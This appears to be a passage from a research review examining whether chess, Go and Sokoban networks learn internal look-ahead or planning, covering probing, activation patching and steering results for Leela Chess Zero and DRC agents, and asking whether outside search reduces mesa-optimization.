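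To choose a move, code runs this transformer once for every legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. Because the code compares options, this is an outside search one move deep under the definition used here, though it uses no tree and Ruoss and colleagues call it playing without explicit search. A chess program that plays using only its evaluator also searches one move deep in this way. A policy network needs only one forward pass to choose a move.

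These are the Elo ratings from their tournament:

| Program | Policy network alone | Evaluator on each legal move | With full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 (400 simulations) |
| Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 (400 simulations) |
| Largest transformer | – | 2,299 | 2,711 (Stockfish, which supplied its training data) |

The transformer also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search (95.6%). However, it was rated 412 Elo points below Stockfish, which gives it an expected score of about 9% against that engine. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether larger networks would close that gap.

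The transformer's best-known result is a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs there was only 2,299. The gap may arise because people often resign lost positions that a program would play on, and because programs may exploit the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The transformer also had some help from Stockfish, whose move the code played when the transformer's top five moves all seemed certain to win and Stockfish agreed. Without this help, the transformer sometimes drifted between winning plans without finishing the game.

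Leela's more recent networks learn still more from search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes one with 191 million weights that solves 93.5% of a set of 10,000 puzzles. It was trained on stored visit counts and game results from self-play, and the paper notes that it "only imitates the recorded search statistics".

### Exchanging search for training

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search a given amount of training can replace. He used AlphaZero's method, with a search of 64 nodes per move, to train about 200 networks of different sizes to play Hex, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. On the 9×9 board, he then varied the search during play from 1 to 512 nodes and recorded the Elo ratings.

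At a fixed playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search compute needed by a factor of about fifteen. If one player needs 225 units of search per move, a player with 100 times as much training compute needs only one unit to play equally well. This trade-off holds until the search is down to one node, at which point the network is effectively playing without search.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation, which is also built into the toy model, is that a search deals with only one position, while training deals with all of them. Training therefore takes a lot of compute, but it is done once and reduces the search needed for every later move.

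The exchange rate between training and search may not hold in other games. Hex on a 9×9 board is simple enough that Jones's best players matched a program that plays perfectly, and training one took about three hours on a single graphics card. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength rises similarly with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but the exchange rate itself was measured in Hex. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's network without search was still more than 2,000 points behind the full program after 40 days of training.

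### Why strong play doesn't settle the question

All these networks learned a great deal from search, but they may not have learned to do it themselves. The results for Go, chess and Hex measure only the networks' moves, which either pattern recognition or look-ahead could produce.

Ruoss and colleagues rule out simple memorization, because only 1.33% of the starting positions in their puzzles appeared in the training data. But rules of thumb also work in positions the network has never seen, so success on new puzzles isn't evidence of look-ahead.

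They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights the same, since a network that calculates move by move would need enough layers to do so. Networks with 2 and 4 layers solved 54.7% and 40.5% of the puzzles, those with 8 and 16 layers solved 79.5% and 81.3%, and one with 32 layers solved 79.5%. One would expect this if the networks looked a few moves ahead, but also if they built complicated patterns out of simpler ones, which takes several layers too.

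A comparison with networks that never had a search to learn from would help more. Anthony and colleagues made a weaker comparison in Hex. They took a network that had already learned to imitate a tree search and continued its training with either expert iteration or REINFORCE, a standard trial-and-error method. Expert iteration learned faster and produced stronger networks. But both versions had already learned from a search. The comparison also measured only playing strength, so the stronger networks could have learned better patterns, more look-ahead or both.

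Mistakes are just as hard to interpret from the move alone. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found chess puzzles that a Leela network solves in its middle layers before its final layers switch to a different move. Distinguishing these puzzles from ones the network doesn't solve at any layer requires looking at its activations, as *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) did with Leela.

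## Do chess networks look ahead on their own, even with a tree search around them?

In some positions, at least one Leela Chess Zero network represents moves several turns ahead and uses them to choose its present move. Leela's developers train its networks on the results of a tree search and normally run them inside one, which suggests that outside search does not remove the need for look-ahead inside the network.

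This finding is evidence of look-ahead, which alone isn't search. To show that the network searches, researchers would have to find it comparing the results of several different moves. To show that it is a mesa-optimizer, they would also have to find the objective it uses to compare them. The evidence for look-ahead comes from the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output.

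### Choosing the puzzles

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a Leela network with 15 layers and about 100 million weights. They examined the policy network alone, without the tree search. Leela's developers had trained it on searches that used an earlier network. It is strong even without search. A slightly smaller Leela network that plays on Lichess this way has reached a rating above 2,600.

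The network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates all the lists at every layer. Its final stage scores a move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about future moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

They needed positions in which look-ahead would help, and started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that each have one winning line of at least three moves. ("Move" here means a ply, so the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's next move.) A tiny Leela network with 390,000 weights helped to filter them. A puzzle stayed in the set only if it met three conditions:

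- The tiny network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%, which suggests that simple rules of thumb don't solve the puzzle.
- The large network gave each of those moves at least 50%. If it had failed, there would be no reason to expect the winning line in its activations.
- The tiny network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was more or less forced.

Only 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained. They are unusual even for puzzles. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece.

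### Evidence that the network uses future moves

One of the puzzles shows how the main experiment works. White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, even though no piece moves there until two plies later.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with *activation patching*, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input to see what the output depends on. For the other input, they made one small change to the original position, such as adding an extra pawn or moving a piece to a different square. They chose changes that made the large network reject the winning move but hardly affected the tiny network. They ran the large network on the original puzzle, replaced the activations for one square at one layer with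 those from the changed position, and measured how much less likely the network became to play the winning move.

In the example, the important square in the network's early layers is h6, where the two positions differ. In the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will give checkmate, and in the last layers it is g6, where the knight lands on the current move.

The same pattern holds on average across the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct move (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other moves) by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the square they had changed. Patching that square lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would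 reduce 50% to 37%. Patching the landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, perhaps because the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles.

The next experiment traced how information about the third move reaches the first. Transformers copy information between squares through *attention heads*, and each head has a weight for every pair of squares that sets how much it copies from one to the other. This network has 360 heads with 4,096 weights each. One of them, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12), mattered far more than the others. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one for copying information from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

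Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had much less effect.

Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads whose weights follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. If the third move puts a rook on h4, for example, the rook heads could carry information about which squares it would attack from there. The researchers blocked heads from carrying information away from the third move's landing square. When they blocked the heads for the piece making that move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Features of the current board don't easily explain this, because the piece hasn't reached that square yet.

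Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small model that predicts a fact from a network's activations. Given the landing square of the first move and the activations after layer 12, the probe predicted the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy on puzzles it had not trained on. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights reached only 15%, so the probe couldn't have computed the answer from the pieces by itself.

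The 92% figure is the best-known result, but it is weaker evidence than the patching experiments. A trained network might encode enough about the current position, such as which squares near the king are open to attack, that a probe could predict the third move even if the network hadn't represented that move. A probe can also read information that the network never uses. The random network doesn't control for either possibility. The patching experiments show that the network's choice depends on what it stores on the future square. Together with the results for the heads, they make a good case for look-ahead in these puzzles.

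### How far ahead, and in which positions?

All of these effects are weaker when the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, zeroing the other 4,095 weights of L12H12 has a larger effect than zeroing the one that seemed to carry the look-ahead, so the head may do something else when there is no sacrifice.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted the puzzles by the squares on which successive moves land. Each label has one digit per move, and moves that land on the same square share a digit. In a 112 puzzle, the opponent's reply lands where the player has just moved, and the player's next move lands elsewhere.

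| Pattern | Typical case | Effect of patching the third move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player continues elsewhere | Strong |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 122 | The opponent moves elsewhere, and the player captures there | Weak |

The same order appears when the pattern occurs two plies later, in moves three to five. L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth move in many of the puzzles where the pattern predicts it. This suggests that the network learned a mechanism it can use at different distances, rather than a separate rule for each. However, Cruz also lists five-move patterns in which the head doesn't behave as predicted.

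Cruz also reports that the network takes account of moves up to the seventh, counting both sides' moves, which is the player's fourth. The evidence for the seventh move is weak. In a set of 2,200 seven-move puzzles, patching that move's square had a small effect, and a probe predicted the square only slightly better from this network than from a random one. The fifth move has a clear effect in some patterns and almost none in others.

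The network also doesn't seem to use the same look-ahead routine every time. Head L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, matters more when it doesn't. In patterns 122 and 123, no single head stands out. The role of the opponent's moves is also unclear, because a probe can read them from the activations but patching their squares has no strong direct effect. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't determine whether the network is doing "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching".

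Even seven plies is short compared with a ladder, a long capturing sequence in Go. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), Haoxing Du studied how Leela Zero, an open-source Go program built on the same principles as AlphaGo Zero, evaluates ladders. Du found that a very small subset of the network's components was causally responsible for these evaluations.

That is compatible with look-ahead but doesn't require it. A ladder usually works unless the defender has a stone in its path, so a few components could judge it by checking for such a stone, without following the moves one by one. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* also found that the network uses the top edge of the board to store information about passing the turn. So where a network stores information doesn't always show what the information is about, and Jenner and colleagues were right to test their guess about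 squares rather than assume it.

The choice of puzzles limits all the chess results. Look-ahead should be most useful in tactical puzzles with a forced win, and the filters removed most of the puzzles that simple rules might solve. We therefore can't infer from these results how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. A quiet position may have several reasonable continuations, and then there is no single third move to patch or to read with a probe.

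### Does the network compare different lines?

Jenner and colleagues followed only the winning line and didn't test whether the network compares it with others. Cruz tested this on positions where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. For each first move, the network's predictions of the second move (the opponent's reply) and the third (the player's next move) also had to be confident. The two first moves and two third moves had to land on four different squares so that patching could separate their effects. Of about 4 million puzzles, only about 600 met all the conditions.

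With the two lines labeled A and B, patching the landing square of B's first move consistently made the network more likely to play A, and patching A's made it more likely to play B. Patching the landing square of B's third move often also made it more likely to play A. The network's choice between the two immediate moves therefore depended on information about where each line leads.

This is good evidence that the network represents more than one line in some positions. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the formula that turns its raw scores into probabilities produces the same effect automatically. If two moves, A and B, each have a probability of 50% and patching lowers B's raw score by 0.5, B's probability falls to 38% and A's rises to 62%. This would happen even if the network used only rules of thumb and never compared the lines.

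L12H12 appears to carry information separately within each line, which would fit a network that scores its candidate moves in parallel and compares them only at this last step. If the network gets the raw scores by evaluating the position at the end of each line by a common standard, it is doing a shallow search. If it has instead learned that certain combinations of a first and third move tend to attract visits from the tree search, it is using look-ahead to recognize a pattern. Cruz's experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and its detailed results come from groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

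### Correct moves that the network drops

Sandmann and colleagues studied the same network and found thousands of positions where look-ahead finds the right move but the network doesn't play it. They used an extended version of the *logit lens*, which shows what the network would output if its later layers added nothing. This gives a complete set of move probabilities after every layer.

Most of the playing strength appears in the late layers. In a tournament between layers, moves read out after layer 5 earned an Elo rating of 993, and those after layer 11 only 1,117. The rating then rose to 1,356 after layer 12, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 at the final output. The heads that carry look-ahead information back to the first move are also in these late layers.

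But sometimes an earlier layer favors the correct move and the final output doesn't. In one puzzle, Black can win by sacrificing a rook. The winning capture has a probability of 88% after layer 10, 61% after layer 13 and 12% at the output, where it ranks behind two quieter rook moves. Sandmann and colleagues call such positions *forgotten puzzles* and found them in four other Leela networks as well.

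The researchers selected "forgotten" puzzles using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, but kept those in which the correct move was the network's top choice at some middle layer and not at the output. The network also had to find the rest of the winning line when given the correct first move. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead.

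A middle layer could have reached the right answer by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three kinds of look-ahead test on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Zeroing the same weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

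They also tested whether the middle layers need look-ahead to find the answer. Using their patching test, they found look-ahead in 85.9% of the puzzles they could use. Among those in which the correct move still ranked first after layer 13, zeroing the one weight in L12H12 removed it from first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed all the head's other weights instead. Zeroing both that one weight and the corresponding weight in a second head removed it in 44.4%.

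These percentages are minimums, since the information may also travel by other routes. Still, in more than half of the cases, nobody has shown that the correct move depended on look-ahead. The network may have found some of those moves by recognizing a typical sacrifice.

### What overrides the correct move?

Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in a puzzle that requires a sacrifice. To measure it, they used terms from the hand-written evaluator of Stockfish 8, such as king safety and the threats each side faces. For each layer ℓ and each term *c*, they calculated how much the layer's preferred moves would change that term:

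$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big(c(s_m) - c(s)\big)$$

Here *s* is the current position, *s*<sub>m</sub> is the position after move *m*, and π<sub>ℓ</sub>(*m*) is the move's probability at layer ℓ. If most of the probability is on moves that protect the king, Δ*c*<sub>ℓ</sub> for king safety is high. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves more than the late layers, which shifted towards protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

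The researchers then used positions from ordinary computer games, not puzzles, to calculate which change in the activations would most reduce the network's preference for dealing with the opponent's threats. They added that change after layer 13, the last layer before the output layer, a technique called *steering*. This raised the share of solved puzzles in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost.

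With the same setting, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that were not used to choose that setting, so pushing it away from caution is often enough to restore the correct move. It is less clear that the push only removes whatever had overridden the look-ahead, because the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so making a network more aggressive should help it with puzzles of any kind.

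Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the Stockfish terms merely pick out captures, checks and sacrifices. Terms that separate these moves well from others did tend to steer better, but three of the four safety-related terms steered better than this relationship predicted, so it isn't the whole explanation. The researchers can't say precisely how the network implements the preference, but they can say roughly where it acts, because 63.4% of forgotten puzzles are still solved until the last step of the final layer.

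### The tree search would have found the move

Leela's network is trained to match the tree search, but the search almost never drops these moves. Sandmann and colleagues ran it on every forgotten puzzle with the settings that had produced the network's training data. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The training loss would therefore have penalized the network for dropping it. Positions like these probably never occurred in training, so the network applied a pattern that had worked in ordinary games.

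The search succeeds because it can evaluate the position after a move instead of judging the move in advance. In the rook sacrifice example, the network's evaluator gives Black a 4.5% chance of winning before the sacrifice and 97.9% after it. Across the forgotten puzzles, the average chance rises from 21.6% to 75.6% once the correct move is on the board. In 97.0% of them, the evaluator scores the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. Hand-written code that tried each move and compared the evaluations would correct most of these mistakes by looking one ply ahead.

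In play, the preference for quiet moves makes the tree search slower to find the solution, because the search visits moves with a low probability less often. Sandmann and colleagues compared the normal engine with a version that took its move probabilities from layer 13 but was otherwise identical. These are the shares of forgotten puzzles in which each version played the correct first move, by the number of nodes the search could use:

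| Source of the move probabilities | 1 node | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer (normal engine) | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

The normal engine solves none of the forgotten puzzles with one node because it then plays the policy network's top move, which is wrong in all of them by definition. With 8 nodes it finds the correct move in more than half of them, and with 2,048 the two versions perform almost equally.

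The final layer still helps, however. On the puzzles the network solves, the version using layer 13 plays the correct move only 76.7% of the time with one node, though it reaches 98.6% with 8.

These results suggest that the outside search is still useful even when the network looks ahead internally. The network can have the right move in its middle layers and lose it in later layers, whereas the tree search recovers the move by evaluating actual positions. This recovery depends on the evaluator. In most of the 49 forgotten puzzles where the training search preferred another move, the evaluator wrongly rated the position after the solution as lost.

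### Is there an objective inside the network?

No one has found an objective inside Leela that is separate from its training target, and none of these studies tested for one directly. They identified squares and attention heads that affect the network's choice in positions where the best move was known. In such positions, a network that looks ahead to win the game, one that looks ahead to win material and one that predicts a tree search's visit counts would often choose the same sacrifice. To tell these objectives apart, researchers would need positions where they lead to different moves, as with the red doors.

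The network's preference for safe play sometimes leads it away from the winning move, but a bias towards certain moves isn't an objective in the sense that Hubinger and colleagues use. To have such an objective, the network would have to score the outcomes of different lines by how safe they are. The forgotten puzzles suggest that look-ahead pushes the network towards one move and other learned tendencies push it towards another, and that the final layer often determines which one it plays. This conflict fits poorly with the picture of a mesa-optimizer that searches for the best way to reach a single goal.

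The results rule out the strongest version of the 2019 suggestion, that a network with a capable search around it will learn no look-ahead of its own. Outside search might still reduce how much look-ahead the network learns, but testing this would require comparing Leela with an equally strong network that never learned from a search, and no such network is available. The transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained also learned from a search, because its training data came from Stockfish. Agents that learned the puzzle game Sokoban without an outside planner provide a partial comparison, in a different game.

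## Do networks plan more when they have no outside planner?

If a planner around a network reduces the pressure to plan inside it, networks trained without one should plan more. The best-studied examples play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Networks trained on Sokoban without a planner build routes for the boxes in their activations, drop routes that fail and choose between alternatives. As the theory predicts, this is closer to search than anything researchers have found in Leela, but the two kinds of network also differ in many other ways.

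### Sokoban agents trained without a planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent with *model-free reinforcement learning*, or trial and error with no explicit world model. The agent earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, and it lost 0.01 at every step. It had no planner and no examples of plans to copy.

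The DRC (short for "deep repeated ConvLSTM") network has a memory laid out like the board. Each layer keeps a list of numbers for every square and updates it using the lists of neighbouring squares. The main version runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries its memory over to the next move. It can therefore continue a computation from one move to the next, whereas Leela's network has to finish within one forward pass.

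After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of levels it had not trained on. Three networks with built-in planning procedures solved 84%, 57% and 56%. But an ordinary deep network with no memory solved 96%, so a high score isn't good evidence of planning.

Guez and colleagues therefore tested whether the DRC could use extra time by making trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. They used levels that a smaller network had failed to solve in ten attempts. The extra steps raised the share of levels solved by about 5%, but did not help a simpler network whose memory wasn't laid out like the board.

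*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) measured the benefit of extra thinking time over the course of training. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, probably because the agent had learned to solve many of those without extra time.

### Reading and editing the plans

A network might use extra time for something other than planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a DRC's activations. They trained probes to predict, for each square, from which direction the agent will next step onto it, if ever, and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it, if ever. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, yet it did far better than probes given the board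 itself.

The answers for all squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes predicted more accurately what it later did. In some levels the agent first formed a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one.

Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route to the solution, where the agent normally takes the short one. A probe has a list of 32 weights for each possible answer, and adding that list to a square's activations pushes the network towards that answer. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

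| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 3, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 94.6% | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56.2% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The result for boxes is more convincing because random edits almost never produced it. For the agent's own route, random edits were far more successful with some random probes than with others.

These edits provide stronger evidence than the patching experiments on Leela because they replaced one complete plan with another that the researchers had chosen in advance.

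### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another DRC. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. The researchers found that 59 of the 96 channels store routes, so they could read plans without a probe. In one channel, for example, a high number on a square means a box there will go right.

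The network builds a plan in several steps:

1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets as the beginnings of routes.
2. Its weights extend each route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They prefer straight lines to turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a route from growing through them.
4. The same weights carry these negative numbers back along a blocked route and erase its last few squares, which leaves room for another route.
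5. Where two routes for a box conflict, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes appeared at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had removed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed.

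To test how much the agent depends on these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the values the channels carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 route channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers also strengthened the weights that extend routes by a factor of 1.4, and the agent then solved a level on a 40×40 board, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

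Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. It clearly generates alternatives and selects among them, which no one has shown for Leela. It is less clear whether the network also has its own objective. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the numbers in the route channels act as a learned estimate of how good each move is, because targets raise them and obstacles lower them.

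This estimate differs from the training reward, which penalizes every step. The route channels don't record a route's length. The agent tends to take short routes because they usually connect a box to a target before longer ones do. The researchers used this tendency to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

The difference is harmless in ordinary levels, but it is the kind of gap between training reward and inner objective Hubinger and colleagues described. One objection is that the network never scores a finished plan. It extends routes and keeps whichever becomes strongest, so the "objective" is spread across the same weights that do the searching. Even so, this network is a much better candidate for a mesa-optimizer than Leela, and it arose without an outside planner.

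### Removing the planner from MuZero

MuZero's outside planner is a tree search, which researchers can remove to see what the network does alone. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues did this on eight tasks in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020). MuZero normally uses the search in three ways: to produce the answers the network trains on, to choose moves in training games, and to choose moves after training.

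In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is the score of the full system. Only the full system searches after training.

| Task | Search only for training answers | Search only for moves in training | Both | Full MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 100 |
| Go on a 9×9 board | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 | 100 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 | 100 |
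| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 | 100 |
| Median of all eight tasks | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 | 100 |

Removing the search after training usually did little harm, and the median fell only from 100 to 90.3. A version that looked just one step ahead in training and used no search afterwards did far worse, with a median of 46.7.

Go and Acrobot were the exceptions. Without search during play, MuZero's win rate in Go against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, fell from 72% to 40%, and its Acrobot score fell from 620 to 203. In Sokoban, the network alone still solved 85% of levels, down from 97% with search.

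These results fit the view that training moves what search finds into the network. They don't show whether the network plans, because Hamrick and colleagues measured scores and didn't examine activations.

In Sokoban, the network alone solved nothing after training in which the search chose the moves but the network didn't learn from deep search results. We would expect this if the network had relied on the planner instead of learning to plan, but also if one-step answers were too poor to learn Sokoban from. The median for the one-step version doesn't help us tell which, because we would need that version's score in Sokoban.

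In Sokoban, even the full system may do some of its planning inside the network. Hamrick and colleagues used a DRC as MuZero's learned world model, which the tree search calls for every imagined move. The network meant to predict the next state therefore has the same kind of structure as the networks that learned to plan by themselves.

### Thinker, an agent that steers its own search

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) divides planning differently between the agent and written code. Before each real move, the agent makes 19 imaginary moves in a learned world model. It chooses each one and decides when to go back to the present position and try something else. The code keeps the search tree and gives the agent a summary, including how often it has tried each move and the average and best results so far.

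Thinker's search is therefore split between outside code, which stores and averages the results, and the network, which chooses what to explore and which real move to make.

After 50 million frames of Sokoban, Thinker solved 94.5% of levels, while an agent trained the same way without the world model solved 56.7%. But the DRC of Guez and colleagues solved 93% after the same number of frames without an outside planner. Building a planner around the network therefore gave little advantage over a network with a suitable memory. Training also took longer, at about seven days for Thinker and two for Chung and colleagues' own DRC on the same hardware.

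Two of their smaller experiments bear more directly on whether outside help replaces computation inside the network. In one, they removed parts of the system. The agent performed well if it had either the summaries of past results or a memory of its own, but it failed to learn to plan if it had neither. A network with memory can thus summarize the search itself when the code doesn't. This suggests that outside help and inside computation are substitutes, at least for summarizing the search.

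In the other experiment, the agent received the summary but couldn't make any imaginary moves. It did worse than an agent with no summary. Chung and colleagues speculate that the value estimates in the summary were so useful that the network relied on them and failed to learn a good representation of the board. When they randomly hid the summary 20% of the time, performance recovered to the level of ordinary training.

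If that explanation is right, the network learned less for itself because it was given a ready-made answer, which is the mechanism behind the 2019 suggestion. However, the network seems to have lost a useful description of the board, not a search, and nobody checked its activations. The agent also became worse at the game, so the outside help didn't make the network's own computation unnecessary.

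### Stockfish's small evaluator and Leela's large network

Strong chess programs combine networks and search in very different proportions. Since 2020, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network called NNUE instead of the hand-written evaluator it used against AlphaZero. NNUE has only a few layers and runs on an ordinary processor. A move changes few of the network's inputs, so the code can update most of the calculation instead of repeating it. This makes NNUE fast enough for Stockfish to search millions of positions per second.

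Stockfish's search also plays out most captures before it calls the evaluator. The evaluator therefore rarely has to detect that a queen is about to be lost, which is one task that look-ahead inside a network would help with. Leela instead combines a large network with a search that examines far fewer positions.

This contrast fits the 2019 suggestion, since the program with the larger outside search has a network with much less room for look-ahead. But Stockfish's developers chose a small network for speed, so its size isn't a result of training. We are also only inferring from the size and structure of Stockfish's evaluator that it does little look-ahead. To test whether outside search changes what a network learns, one would have to train the same network under each search and compare the results.

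### Why these comparisons don't settle the question

The most natural comparison is between the DRC, which had no outside planner and clearly learned to plan, and Leela, which has one and shows only look-ahead. But at least three other differences between the two systems could explain this contrast.

**Architecture.** The DRC has a memory shaped like the board and applies the same weights repeatedly, which suits a procedure that extends a route square by square. Leela's network can't repeat a layer within a forward pass. This difference may not be decisive, because Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent without such a memory. However, the best evidence of planning comes from DRCs.

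A Sokoban plan is a set of paths on the board, with no opponent to interfere. A chess plan has to allow for different replies, and two lines may use the same squares with different pieces on them. This makes a chess plan harder to store square by square, and harder for researchers to find.

The DRC learned from rewards, and Leela learned from the results of a tree search. Training on search results may encourage look-ahead, as AlphaZero's training loss suggests, but having the search available may discourage it. Leela had both, so we can't tell from its look-ahead how large either effect is.

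Researchers also have no common unit for the amount of planning. The Leela studies measured changes in the probability of a move, while the Sokoban studies measured how often editing the agent's plan changed its route.

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) applies the same measure to four kinds of agent: MuZero, Thinker, a DRC, and IMPALA. IMPALA has no planner, and the paper treats it as not planning. The paper tests how well another network can predict an agent's next five actions from its inner state, and a prediction counts only if all five are correct. The inner states of MuZero and Thinker improved the predictions by similar amounts, which the paper attributes to their explicit plans.

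The results for the DRC and IMPALA were harder to interpret. Their inner states may contain plans or may just describe the situation in a form that is easier to learn from, and predicting actions doesn't show which is true. The four agents also differ in architecture and training. For agents with an explicit plan, the measure largely reflects the outside planner's behavior, not whether the network also plans internally.

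### An experiment that would isolate the planner

A better experiment would train identical networks on the same game and vary only how they use search during training. Switching the search on or off afterward wouldn't be enough, because that leaves the weights unchanged. Leela has the same weights, and therefore the same look-ahead, whether its search uses one node or 2,048. The search that matters is the one used while the network learned, which can differ from the one used in normal play. Sandmann and colleagues list separate settings for producing Leela's training data and for normal play, with an exploration constant within the tree of 1.32 in one and 1.745 in the other.

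The experiment needs four networks:

| | Learns only from rewards | Also learns from the search's results |
|---|---|---|
| **Network chooses the moves alone** | Has to plan for itself, like the DRC | Has to predict the search but can't rely on it during play |
| **Search chooses the moves** | Can rely on the search and doesn't have to predict it | Can rely on the search but has to predict it, like AlphaZero |

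If search outside a network reduces planning inside it, the networks in the bottom row should plan less than those directly above them. If training on search results encourages planning, the networks on the right should plan more than those on the left. The bottom-left network most closely matches the 2019 suggestion, and AlphaZero isn't in that cell.

Researchers would then use probes and activation patching on all four networks. They would need positions that all four solve, and several training runs for each cell, because two runs of the same method can differ. This approach has also been used outside games. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) applies the same two steps as the Leela and Sokoban work, probing followed by an intervention, to networks that plan delivery-style routes.

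The networks should also be equally strong when they play without search. Otherwise, one network might plan more only because it has learned more of everything. But matching their strength could hide part of the effect, because planning is part of what makes a network strong. If an outside planner causes a network to learn less look-ahead, the network will be weaker on its own, and the extra training needed to make up for that may teach it to look ahead after all. Researchers should therefore compare the networks twice, once after equal amounts of training and once at equal strength.

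Hamrick and colleagues have already trained networks close to these four. Their versions used search to produce the training answers, to choose moves during training, for both or for neither, with the same architecture for each task. The main flaw is that the versions without deep search still looked one step ahead in a learned model when producing the training answers. Hamrick and colleagues found no sign that the two uses of search strengthen or weaken each other's effect on the score, but this may not hold for their effect on planning.

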